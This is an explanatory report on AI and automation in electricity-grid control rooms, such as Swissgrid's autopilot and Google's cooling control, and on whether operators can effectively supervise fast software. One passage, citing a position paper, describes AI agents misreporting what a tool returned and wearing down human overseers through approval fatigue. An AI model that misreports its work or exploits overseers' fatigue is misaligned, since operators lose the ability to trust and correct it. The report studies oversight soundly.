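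Most of these systems rely on a promise that people will make the decisions. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, a German research institute, added a technical barrier to GridCompanion, its assistant for the companies that run local networks. The institute says GridCompanion can read from existing systems but cannot write to them, so it cannot send commands. The institute began practical tests in its control-room laboratory in 2025 (Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, 2025). The read-only connection rules out direct control, whatever the language model produces, but an operator could still follow bad advice.

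### What new research money is buying

In July 2026, Amazon Web Services and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another US government laboratory, announced a joint project to develop and evaluate AI tools for emergencies such as wildfires, hurricanes and cyberattacks (PNNL, 2026). The work will take place in PNNL's Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which PNNL describes as a simulated control room. The tools will combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of grid physics to reduce the errors that language models make when they work alone.

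Todd Hay, an engineer at PNNL, argues that people cannot keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. He describes the remedy as tools that help a human "make an informed decision", though no one can do so in that time. Such tools could help an operator prepare for these swings or recover from them, but automatic equipment would have to make the immediate response. In Amazon's concept, which Wang (2026) calls a "co-operator", thousands of simulations identify risks and options for a "human in the lead".

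The PNNL project supports the Genesis Mission, a programme that the US Department of Energy launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports nearly 300 projects across all fields. For the grid, the department aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster in planning, new connections, operations and security, but this target does not specify which of those decisions people would still make.

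The projects announced so far mostly concern advice and planning. Arizona State University leads a team that will build an AI to assess stresses such as extreme weather and offer solutions to grid operators, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year effort to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours so that planners can see how new customers would affect the network. The laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab, Amazon Web Services Partner to Connect AI Data Centers* reports that it is also working with Amazon to adapt its GridSearch software to help connect data centres faster. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) includes a project on optimising an Alaskan utility.

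Faster studies can still shift decisions away from people. A planner cannot inspect a billion results, and someone has to choose which scenarios to run and what counts as an acceptable outcome. Those choices correspond to the constraints and objectives of a dispatch problem.

In Britain, the research is closer to dispatch. NESO is working with Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, on what it calls the Grand Optimiser. NESO expects it to make the control room's instructions to power stations, wind farms and batteries more efficient. If NESO adopts the results, the project could influence what plants do within minutes.

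### Cooling plants went first

Google gave AI direct control in its data centres years before any of these projects. A data centre's cooling plant has pumps, chillers and cooling towers that affect one another and respond differently as the weather changes. In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that neural networks could recommend better settings based on sensor readings such as temperatures, power use and pump speeds. Some networks predicted energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within safe limits. Staff checked the recommendations and put them into effect.

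Staff found this took too much effort. In 2018, DeepMind described the next version in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the software read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. It sent those actions to the data centre's local control system, which carried them out without a person's approval.

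The designers added several safeguards. The software rejected actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It checked the rest against a list of limits, and the local control system then checked those actions again. Operators could turn off AI control at any time and return the plant to its conventional rules. DeepMind also kept the software within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. The company reported savings of about 12% at first and about 30% after several months, as the software gathered more data. These are the company's own figures and are not directly comparable with the 40% from 2016.

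Later trials in ordinary commercial buildings used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for good results. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in tests at two sites, compared with the existing controls. Learning by trial is risky on equipment that people depend on, so the software had to start from existing data and stay within limits. These savings are smaller than Google's but may be a better guide to what ordinary buildings can achieve.

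Others have since adopted the approach. Jim Gao, who worked on Google's system, co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial cooling. Meta reported in 2024 that a reinforcement learning model trained in a simulator had cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% in a pilot.

Direct AI control suits cooling better than it suits a national grid. A building warms slowly, so there is usually time to react to a bad setting, and the harm stays on one site. Conventional controls are also ready to take over, whereas a grid operator would have to provide a comparable fallback itself.

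### The Swiss autopilot

Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot brought machine learning into direct control on a national grid. When companies buy or produce more or less electricity than their customers use, Swissgrid has to make up the difference with balancing energy from plants under contract. Of the three products it can choose from, replacement reserve is the cheapest on average, followed by manual frequency restoration reserve. Automatic frequency restoration reserve responds fastest and costs the most. Manual reserve is so called because control-room staff traditionally decided when to use it.

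According to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting* (2025), the software uses machine learning to forecast the imbalance, then solves an optimisation problem to find the cheapest combination of the three products. Suppose it forecasts a shortage of 100 MW for the next 15 minutes, or 25 megawatt-hours. With invented prices of €80 per megawatt-hour for the manual reserve and €150 for the automatic one, buying the manual reserve early costs €2,000, while leaving the shortage to the automatic reserve costs €3,750. If Swissgrid buys the manual reserve and the shortage turns out to be only 60 MW, it has 40 MW too much and must pay plants to reduce their output, which it calls a counter-activation.

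Swissgrid began a trial in November 2023 and introduced the Optimizer as a decision-support tool in May 2024. Operators hardly used it at first. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Swissgrid's own account, reports that they doubted a machine could do better than people who had activated balancing energy for decades, and that the tool took a lot of time to use. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. The teams involved then agreed at a joint meeting to try the tool and raise its usage rate as far as possible, and between January and May 2025 they turned it into an autopilot.

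Google's staff had also found that acting on recommendations took too much effort. Both companies solved the problem by removing the approval step. That saves work, but operators may also ignore a tool because they have noticed a fault in its advice. Under the autopilot, an operator who distrusts the software has to intervene, whereas before she could ignore its recommendation.

By November 2025, the autopilot performed 96% of balancing-energy activations. Swissgrid compares it with the results of human operators:

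| Measure | Operators | Autopilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the imbalance forecast | 81 MW | 51 MW | −37% |
| Projected annual cost | €256 million | €198 million | −23% |
| Replacement and manual reserve activated | 240 GW | 302 GW | +26% |
| Automatic reserve activated | 192 GW | 139 GW | −28% |
| Counter-activations | 51 GW | 56 GW | +10% |

The savings come from buying cheap energy early instead of expensive energy late. Buying early requires confidence in the forecast, and the extra counter-activations happen when the forecast is wrong. Swissgrid says the autopilot can take the "riskier, but economically optimal path". The people who designed the system decided how much risk to accept, and the operator on shift now works with the result.

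These figures come from the system's owner, and the annual cost is a projection. The wider fall in balancing energy also has other causes. Swissgrid (2026) reports that automatic reserve energy fell 22% in the first ten months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but names better solar forecasts by market participants as a key reason. The autopilot ran for only about half of that period.

In February 2026, Swissgrid (2026) still described a tool that determines how much energy the grid needs and activates it fully automatically. Steiner says operators regularly check and categorise the results. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* adds that they keep an overview and concentrate on higher-level control. In the first section's terms, they have moved from approving plans to reviewing them. They are on the loop only if they can also stop the software in time, and Swissgrid's descriptions do not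 explain how an operator would suspend it. The slower reserves take minutes to deliver, so it is at least possible to stop the software in time.

A new pricing rule was due to test the system from January 2026. It lets a company gain by deviating from its schedule in the direction that helps the grid, whereas the old rule gave companies reason to follow their schedules. If the autopilot orders 100 MW to cover a shortage and companies respond to the price by adding another 60 MW, the grid ends up with 60 MW too much. The forecasting model had been trained on two years of data in which companies did not behave this way, and Swissgrid expected "fundamental challenges".

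To solve this, it proposed combining that model with a second one trained on recent data, and using a third to weigh the two. It also planned dashboards, alarms and joint training for staff. The results published in November 2025 predate the new rule, so they do not show how well the autopilot works under it.

### Does AI switch grid equipment without approval?

Calling up balancing energy changes what power plants produce but does not open or close switches on the network. Elsewhere in Switzerland, software that does not use machine learning adjusts network equipment without approval. *Den Netzbetrieb mit Modellen optimieren* (Rothermann, 2025) describes the method at BKW Power Grid, a regional network company. An optimisation system calculates the best voltages every minute, mainly to reduce the energy lost in the lines. Carrying out every result would wear out the transformers' tap changers,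 the mechanisms that adjust their voltage, so a script selects the results that matter and sends them automatically to transformers and generators.

Many local networks also restore power automatically. After a fault, software locates the damaged section, opens switches on either side of it and reconnects the other customers by a different route. The software usually follows fixed rules, as protective relays do, or runs a limited search.

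None of the European and American grid operators discussed here has documented a learning system that opens or closes high-voltage switches in regular service without a person's approval. China is harder to assess. Chinese cities have automatic restoration schemes, and State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, which run most of the country's network, have both announced large AI models for grid work. However, the announcement of a model does not reveal whether it is allowed to operate switches by itself. The lack of a confirmed Chinese case is therefore not evidence that none exists.

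### Software that trades battery power

A battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Its owner must predict prices, make offers and control the charge, often for every five or fifteen minutes of the day. With *π*ₜ for the price in interval *t*, *c*ₜ for the energy bought, *d*ₜ for the energy sold, *e*ₜ for the energy stored and *E* for the battery's capacity, a simple version of the problem is:

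maximise Σ *π*ₜ(*d*ₜ − *c*ₜ)
subject to *e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ + 0.85*c*ₜ − *d*ₜ, and 0 ≤ *e*ₜ ≤ *E*

The factor 0.85 means the battery loses 15% of the energy it buys. If it buys 100 megawatt-hours at €30 each and sells the remaining 85 at €110 each, the owner earns €9,350 − €3,000 = €6,350. If the evening price reaches only €35, the sale brings in €2,975 and the owner loses €25. Almost all the profit depends on the price forecast, so the software keeps updating the forecast and changing its offers.

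Companies already sell software that makes offers in electricity markets. Tesla has for years marketed Autobidder, which makes offers and controls batteries, and which was used early on at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia. According to Industrial News, the German company 1KOMMA5° says its Heartbeat AI trades solar power from customers' homes in day-ahead and intraday markets and will also sell frequency reserve. Valmet's *Autopilot system for regulating power production and consumption* advertises automated offers and control for five kinds of reserve. These are suppliers' descriptions, and they do not show how often staff change an offer before it goes out.

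Power plants can respond automatically too. Zaugg (2022) describes how the Swiss company Alpiq pools an industrial heating plant with five other sites and sells their flexibility to Swissgrid. An algorithm adjusts the pool every two seconds so that the promised power is always available. In *Redispatch 1.0*, the German software company SOPTIM claims that its product needs no manual step to check and accept a grid operator's order to change a plant's output.

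Once the battery owner and the grid operator both automate, an instruction can pass from one computer to another without anyone reading it. The owner's software makes an offer designed to maximise profit, the grid operator's software accepts or rejects it to minimise total cost, and the battery follows the resulting instruction. People still choose both objectives and set limits, such as the lowest permitted charge or the number of cycles per day. The owner can withdraw the battery, and staff at a grid operator such as CAISO can block an instruction. Utilities also control home thermostats remotely, which raises the question of who bears the discomfort.

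### What each system may do

The table gives each system's latest status, as described by its developers and users. If a system only advises, the operator stops it by not following its advice.

| System | Status | What it may do alone | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, TenneT | In use | Calculate and compare switching plans | Operators, who choose a plan and do the switching |
| AI Genie, CAISO | In use | Analyse outage requests and raise alerts | Reviewers, who decide on each request |
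| eGridGPT | In development; alarm dashboard presented in June 2026 | Process alarms and suggest responses | Operators, who take any action themselves |
| GridMind | Research, tested on standard grid models | Run simulations and explain results | The user |
| Study agents, RTE | Early tests | Change and simulate a model of the grid | Engineers, who validate each stage |
| GridCompanion | Laboratory tests in 2025 | Read data and make recommendations | Operators; the software cannot send commands |
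| PNNL and Amazon's tools | Evaluation planned in a simulated control room | Analyse and recommend | Researchers and operators in the tests |
| Genesis Mission grid projects | First awards announced in July 2026 | Mostly simulate and advise, as planned | Planners and operators who receive the results |
| Google's cooling control | Direct control reported in 2018 | Adjust cooling equipment within limits | Data-centre operators at any time; local controls can also reject an action |
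| Optimizer Autopilot, Swissgrid | In operation since May 2025 | Forecast imbalances, then choose and activate balancing energy | Operators monitor it; Swissgrid does not explain how they suspend it |
| Voltage optimisation, BKW | In operation; no machine learning | Adjust transformers and generators | BKW, which runs the script |
| Battery trading software | On sale and in use | Make offers and control charging | The owner; the grid operator can block instructions |

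## Can people supervise a system that works faster than they do?

People can supervise fast software if they don't have to check everything it does. A control-room operator at TenneT has time to examine the next day's switching plan with some care. If software instead sent her a new recommendation every two minutes, she would have to skip some checks or rush all of them. Months of watching a reliable system can also weaken the attention and skill she will need if it fails.

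Much of the research on how supervision fails comes from outside energy and resource systems, in settings such as software development, exam marking and drone flights. Studies of grid operators are few and small, and they mostly test whether operators can use a tool and what they think of it, not whether they notice its mistakes.

### How much can one person check?

Suppose, with invented figures, that software recommends 30 actions an hour and that a proper check takes five minutes. In that time the operator looks at the forecast, at the lines the action would affect, and at what would happen if one of them failed. Thirty such checks take 150 minutes. One person who does nothing else can therefore check at most 12 recommendations an hour, or 40%. With *r* recommendations an hour, *m* minutes per check and *n* people, the largest share they can check is:

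share = 60*n* / (*rm*), up to a maximum of 1

Three people could check everything, since they have 180 minutes between them. One person could do it only by cutting each check to two minutes, which probably means not checking what happens if a line fails. The average also makes the workload look more manageable than it is, because recommendations don't arrive evenly. A storm would bring more of them while alarms and telephone calls were also taking up the operator's time.

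In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which leaves less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more selective approaches, such as looking for points the system had awarded unjustly or concentrating on borderline cases. The study reports participants' experiences rather than the share of errors they caught. Marking errors are also easier to fix than errors in running a grid, since a teacher can correct a mark a week later.

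Thirty recommendations an hour make 720 a day. If 1% are wrong and staff catch 60% of the errors, the number of wrong actions that take effect each day is:

720 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 2.88

If the operator catches 60% of the errors, about three a day get through. That rate is optimistic for someone working alone. If she checks a random 40% of the recommendations and spots every error in them, she catches only 40% of the errors, and more than four a day get through. To do better, she needs colleagues or a good sense of which recommendations to spend five minutes checking. She and her colleagues would have to catch 98% of the errors to let through only one wrong action a week.

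| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors that staff catch | Wrong actions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.5 |

The last row matters most for supervision. If better software makes only a tenth as many errors, its supervisors may well become less watchful. Even if they catch only 45% of errors instead of 90%, fewer wrong actions get through than with the poorer software. A system can therefore be safer despite weaker supervision, as long as the remaining errors are no worse than the old ones. The table does not account for severity. It counts a needless switching operation and an overloaded line in a storm as one error each, though no grid operator would treat them as equal.

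People also reject good advice. If staff reject 2% of the sound recommendations in this example, they turn down about 14 good plans a day and stop four bad ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people overrode accurate outputs because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm is done by rejecting a good plan compared with accepting a bad one.

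### Why attention and skill decline

Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on around you and understanding it well enough to act. People who do a task themselves gain much of it without trying. Suppose a system like Switzerland's has spent the evening covering a growing shortage and has used up most of the cheap reserve. Then a data feed fails and the software stops. An operator who had bought that energy herself would already know how little reserve remained and that the wind was dropping faster than forecast, while one who had been watching a status light would have to find out both as the shortage grew.

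Automation bias can affect even an operator who is paying attention. She treats the software's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence, so she may accept a recommendation that the measurements contradict, or overlook an overload because the software raised no alarm. People are also more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own, a tendency that psychologists call anchoring. An operator who has read that a plan is safe may take an ambiguous line measurement as confirmation, even though it would have worried her if she had seen it first.

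Approval can also become a habit. In the example, a 1% error rate means that operators see more than three hours of correct advice between errors, on average. At 0.1%, the gap is about 33 hours, or four eight-hour shifts. On most days, a careless check therefore has the same result as a careful one and leaves more time for other work. NERC describes control-room operators drifting from checking a recommendation to just pressing the button. This doesn't have to happen. PJM's dispatchers often passed over the middle one of their three solutions. They had a reason to compare the options, which a single "accept" button does not provide.

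Skills fade more slowly, over months or years. Swissgrid's autopilot handles 96% of activations, so an operator who used to make 100 would now make four, if the total stayed the same. A new recruit may never make enough activations to learn to recognise a bad one.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge combined these problems in what she called an irony of automation. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough to program and leave people the rest, including the rare and difficult cases. Automation also takes away the routine work that gave people practice. The operator therefore has to step in when the task is hardest, with less recent experience than earlier operators had and less knowledge of what led up to the problem. Sterz and colleagues add that organisations often buy software because it decides better than their experts, and then appoint the same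 experts to supervise it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them. It may misreport what a tool returned and carry the mistake into later steps. Meanwhile, the user has to pursue her own task, judge whether each step is safe and answer repeated requests for permission. Eventually she stops paying close attention to what she is approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

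In research on experienced programmers who supervised coding agents, the programmers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. A grid operator could similarly assume that a switching plan is safe because it has passed the software's own failure check. That check is unreliable if the forecast it uses is wrong.

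Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly use people's responses to train language models, so careless approvals can reinforce poor work. A grid company that trained a recommendation tool on its operators' past choices would run the same risk. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help a person catch up after an absence, rotation between duties, and regular practice without the software. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it does not deal with power grids. Its case for approval fatigue is plausible for a control room, but it gives no rate of missed errors.

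### What have studies of grid operators found?

The fullest test in a working control room was of GridOptions, the Dutch tool that proposes switching plans. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks, and nobody failed. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools scored 69, which the researchers call moderate.

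Three of the eight then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. They rated their workload at 0 out of 100 and the tool's usability at about 92. These ratings deserve less weight than the task scores because the researchers picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first round. Two of the study's five authors are also affiliated with TenneT.

The recordings showed that operators almost perfectly followed the 20 steps the researchers had expected, from opening the tool to viewing the exact switching actions. The only exception was that they sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they would open the substation drawing, because they already knew which switches the plan involved. An expert should be able to skip those steps, but an operator who had stopped checking would skip them too. The test could not distinguish between these explanations because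 it included no poor recommendations for anyone to catch, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a more stressful situation might have given different results.

An earlier experiment found the opposite of automation bias. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested a prototype neural network called ACAT in PNNL's simulated control room. ACAT recommended how to handle overloads that would follow if a piece of equipment failed. The only participant, a research engineer with control-room experience, played three control-room roles at once. He solved each scenario with and without ACAT, on different days, in trials of about ten minutes.

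The one person who used ACAT, an early prototype, was slightly faster without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Variation in the interval between his heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises, suggested a slightly higher load early in the trials with ACAT. He often disregarded the advice. ACAT identified parts of the network by number, whereas operators know them by substation name, and some of its recommendations went against normal operating practice. A trial with one person cannot show how operators in general behave, but it suggests that advice can add to the workload because someone has to translate it, judge it and, if it is poor, still find the answer.

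How much operators can check also depends on how far ahead they are deciding. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators described their reasoning aloud. A day ahead, operators have time to compare plans, but the weather forecasts diverge and they don't yet know where the overload will be. In real time, they know exactly which line is affected but have very little time to decide.

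Koster and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work between operator and software differently at each stage. After a sudden failure, the operator would restrict the search before it starts, for example to one region and to actions that take less than five minutes. The software would then calculate options within those limits, and she would choose one. She would use more of her judgement to set the limits, which she can do quickly because she knows the grid, than to inspect a long list of options afterwards. When planning for the day ahead, she would ask the software to test whether a plan made for one weather forecast also works under another. The study did not measure whether these designs lead to better decisions.

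*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed grid operators in the Nordic countries and received 15 responses. The respondents reported that a more volatile grid requires more active balancing, and they regarded automation as essential, but they were concerned about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience of outdated systems and too many tools had made them hesitant. A survey of 15 people's attitudes can identify concerns, but it cannot establish how common they are or how well operators supervise automated systems.

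None of these four studies measured how often operators catch wrong recommendations. In principle, researchers could measure this without much difficulty by planting faulty plans among sound ones in a simulator, varying how rare the faults are, and counting how many the operators stop. Until someone does this with enough operators, there is no measured figure for a grid to compare with the 60% in the time budget.

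### Where decision support helps

A person can often check a plan in minutes even if she could never have found it herself. A part of the grid with 20 switches, each either open or closed, has 2²⁰ arrangements, or just over a million. At five minutes each, an operator would need about ten years to examine them all without a break. Viebahn and colleagues say grid operators leave much of the low-cost relief from switching unused because there are so many possibilities. Software can search the arrangements and present a few good ones. The operator then only has to confirm that the plan she picks is safe, with the help of conventional simulation tools. She still cannot confirm that it is the best plan available, so she has to trust the search on that.

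This is a good reason to think that people can supervise software that works faster than they do when it does a lot of work to produce a few proposals, as in day-ahead planning. It does not help when the software produces many separate actions that each need their own check.

Another reason to use the tools is to relieve overload. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* summarises the work of an international group of power-system experts, which surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. The group presents AI as a way to deal with excess data, mental load and manual work, with alarm handling among its main examples. It also cites a warning from finance, where heavy reliance on technology has raised concern that human judgement is losing its role. ERCOT, which uses machine learning, expects recommendations to help its operators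 make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments, but it offers no measurement of those decisions.

Measurements of lower workload come from other fields. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), people assessed disaster scenes in a simulated drone task, with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, they reported less workload on all three scales, and they rated it highly for trust. These results are encouraging for staff who face hundreds of alarms an hour. But a complacent operator would also report little effort and high trust, so the ratings need to be read alongside a count of correct decisions.

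Sterz and colleagues find mixed results in the wider research, including cases in which people did detect a system's errors. They describe one method that makes better use of a person's time. The software calculates a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. It acts by itself if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a set.

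If this method let the software settle 18 of the 30 recommendations in the time budget, the operator would have five minutes for each of the other 12. But the guarantee is statistical and depends on new cases resembling the old ones, which is least likely in an extreme storm. The method would also leave her with only the doubtful cases, much as Bainbridge feared, and take away the easy ones she could practise on.

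AI might also build skills. Picault and Goubet observe that experts at the French grid operator are too busy to teach newcomers much. They suggest that an AI assistant could guide trainees through simulation tools and propose other ways to approach a study. A trainee who uses it to try out 50 line failures in a week may learn more than one who waits for them to happen, though she may learn less if she only asks it for the answer.

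### What if many companies use AI at once?

An operator can supervise her own company's software well and still not see the combined effect of every company's software. At RAND, a US research organisation, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues simulated this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025). The "operators" in their simulation are companies that either generate electricity or buy it for groups of customers, not control-room staff. The companies take turns changing how much they produce or consume, and each one loses if total production and consumption do not match. Adding up their results gives a score for the whole grid.

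A company in the model usually picks a profitable option but sometimes picks a poor one. The probability that it chooses action *a* is:

Pr(*a*) = exp(*Tu*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*Tu*(*a*′))

Here *u*(*a*) is the company's payoff from the action, and the sum covers every action *a*′ available to it. The number *T* sets how strongly the company favours the best option. Companies with AI can choose any possible action, while companies without it can choose only actions close to what they are already doing. To use invented numbers, a company producing 200 MW might choose between 190 and 210 MW without AI, and between 0 and 400 MW with it. An unlucky choice could then cut the grid's supply by as much as 10 MW without AI and 200 MW with it. Neighbouring companies can make up for a loss of 10 MW in a turn or two, but perhaps not for a loss of 200 MW.

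The study ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption, from one generator and one buyer using AI up to twelve of each. With a few AI users, the score rose steadily and stayed high. As their number grew, it rose faster, but more and more runs fell into a much worse state and stayed there. The companies without AI had acted as a buffer because they could make only small changes.

The working paper attributes the decline to the size of the mistakes that a wide menu allows. The decline does not require a mixture of companies with and without AI, since the original version of the model, in which every company has the full menu, also tended to fall into the bad state. RAND's summary for general readers suggests that companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but companies in the model do not try to understand each other.

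Only one of the four AI abilities in the simulations did this damage. The other three were faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger preference for the best option. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or keeping AI out of critical positions. The simulations contain no human supervisor, so they more directly support another of the paper's suggestions, limiting the range of actions the software may take. The working paper has not gone through formal peer review, the team could not fully reproduce the study it built on, and the model has no power lines that can overload. The results are a reason to look for such effects on real grids rather than evidence that they occur there.

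RAND has also modelled the benefits of software that manages heating and cooling in commercial buildings, estimating that during one very cold week in Europe it would more than double energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%.

### Does a control-room operator meet the conditions for effective oversight?

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can supervise a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning she can change what the system does or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. She needs self-control, so she can decide on an action and carry it through. And she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to prevent the harm. The definition assumes that oversight is meant to reduce risk, an assumption that suits a power grid.

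An operator who chooses between switching plans at TenneT has causal power, because nothing happens without her. Someone who supervises an autopilot has it only if she can stop the software in time and another way of running the grid is ready. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In a control room, a "reject" button is close to a pseudo-option if a line will overload in three minutes and nobody has a second plan. The experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people sense when they lack a real choice. Participants supervised a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash.

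The time budget matters because it limits what the operator can know. She needs to know the state of the grid, the forecast behind the recommendation, when the tool is unreliable, and what will happen if she refuses, but she does not have to understand every calculation in the software. She can probably learn what she needs to know for the 12 recommendations she has time to check, but not for the other 18, even if her screen displays all the information.

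An operator's self-control depends heavily on the job, not only on her character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles who has so little to do that no normal person could keep paying attention. A quiet night shift beside an autopilot is similar. A storm creates the opposite problem, because alarms and calls pull the operator away from a check before she can finish it. Staffing, breaks and rotation can help with both problems, but telling her to concentrate will not do much.

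Managers can give control-room operators a goal that competes with keeping the power on, even though operators generally want to do that and their intentions would seem the easiest condition to meet. Swissgrid's push to raise the Optimizer's usage rate gave the tool a fair trial, but an operator with a usage target has a reason to accept advice she doubts. She may also expect more blame for a costly override than for a mistake she makes by following the software's advice.

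According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and an effective supervisor is someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. On this view, an operator who had time to check 12 of 30 recommendations would be hard to blame for an error among the other 18, even if her name is on the approval. The managers who decided how many recommendations she would receive, and how many colleagues would share them, had more power to prevent the error.

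## What do past blackouts show about human and automatic decisions?

Blackout investigations reconstruct what operators knew and did while a grid was failing, evidence that most tests of control-room tools lack. AI did not cause any of the four blackouts described here. In Ohio in August 2003, operators had more than an hour to act but did not know they needed to. In Switzerland and Italy six weeks later, operators knew about the problem but coordinated too slowly. In Germany in November 2006, staff set off the failure by switching off a line. In Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the final collapse took less than a minute and a half, too little time for anyone to switch equipment by hand.

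A person can stop a failure that has already begun only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until collapse

### Ohio, August 2003: no alarms for an hour and a half

FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, relied on software to alert its control-room operators when equipment failed. On 14 August 2003 that software stopped working. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and did not begin to suspect a software failure for more than 90 minutes. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, which covers the interim findings of the official US-Canadian inquiry, reports that the operators were unaware of the disconnections and "took no action". The regional grid operator in Indiana missed the problem too.

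ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* reports that operators recognised the problem at 15:41, when the lights in the control room flickered, and that this was too late to stabilise the grid. About half an hour later the failure spread. Power for northern Ohio began to flow the long way round Lake Erie, and automatic equipment disconnected lines and power plants across the region. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that 50 million people lost 61,800 MW of supply.

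A person could probably have kept the failure local. In the Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, an investigator named Silverstein says the wider blackout would not have occurred if FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 MW of demand in northern Ohio. That is about 2.4% of the demand the blackout eventually cut off. Control-room operators in Texas ordered far larger cuts in February 2021, but an operator who sees no alarms has no reason to cut power to part of a city.

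NERC holds the operators partly responsible for not recognising that the alarm software had failed. If they had known, they could have warned their neighbours to watch the Ohio grid more closely, although no procedure specifically required them to. A failed alarm system looks much like a working one that has no alarms to show. Automation bias, described in the previous section, would make the failure harder to notice, but FirstEnergy also lacked other adequate ways to monitor its grid.

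The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) recommended mandatory reliability standards and better training and certification for operators, according to ACHR News' *Task force issues final report on 2003 blackout* (2004). According to ENR, three of the recommendations concerned constant, real-time data on the state of the grid and better modelling tools. So the investigators wanted both more capable operators and better software to inform them.

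### Italy, September 2003: 24 minutes and one telephone call

On the night of 28 September 2003, Italy was importing up to 6,700 MW over its northern border, about 300 MW more than it had agreed with its neighbours. The fullest timeline is in the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators.

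At 03:01, current jumped from a Swiss line, the Lukmanier, to a tree, and the line disconnected. Several automatic attempts to reconnect it failed, as did a manual attempt at 03:08. A protective device blocked the reconnection because the electrical angle between the two ends of the line had grown too large. Another Swiss line, the San Bernardino, was now overloaded. Experts later calculated that it could withstand the overload for about 15 minutes, but the operators on duty did not know of this limit.

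At 03:11, ETRANS, which coordinated the Swiss grid, telephoned the Italian grid operator, GRTN, and asked it to reduce imports by 300 MW. GRTN had done so by 03:21. ETRANS had taken ten minutes to call and GRTN ten more to respond, which exceeded the 15 minutes available, and the reduction was too small anyway. At 03:25, the San Bernardino line also short-circuited to a tree, probably because it was sagging from the heat. Within about 12 seconds, automatic equipment had disconnected the remaining lines into Italy.

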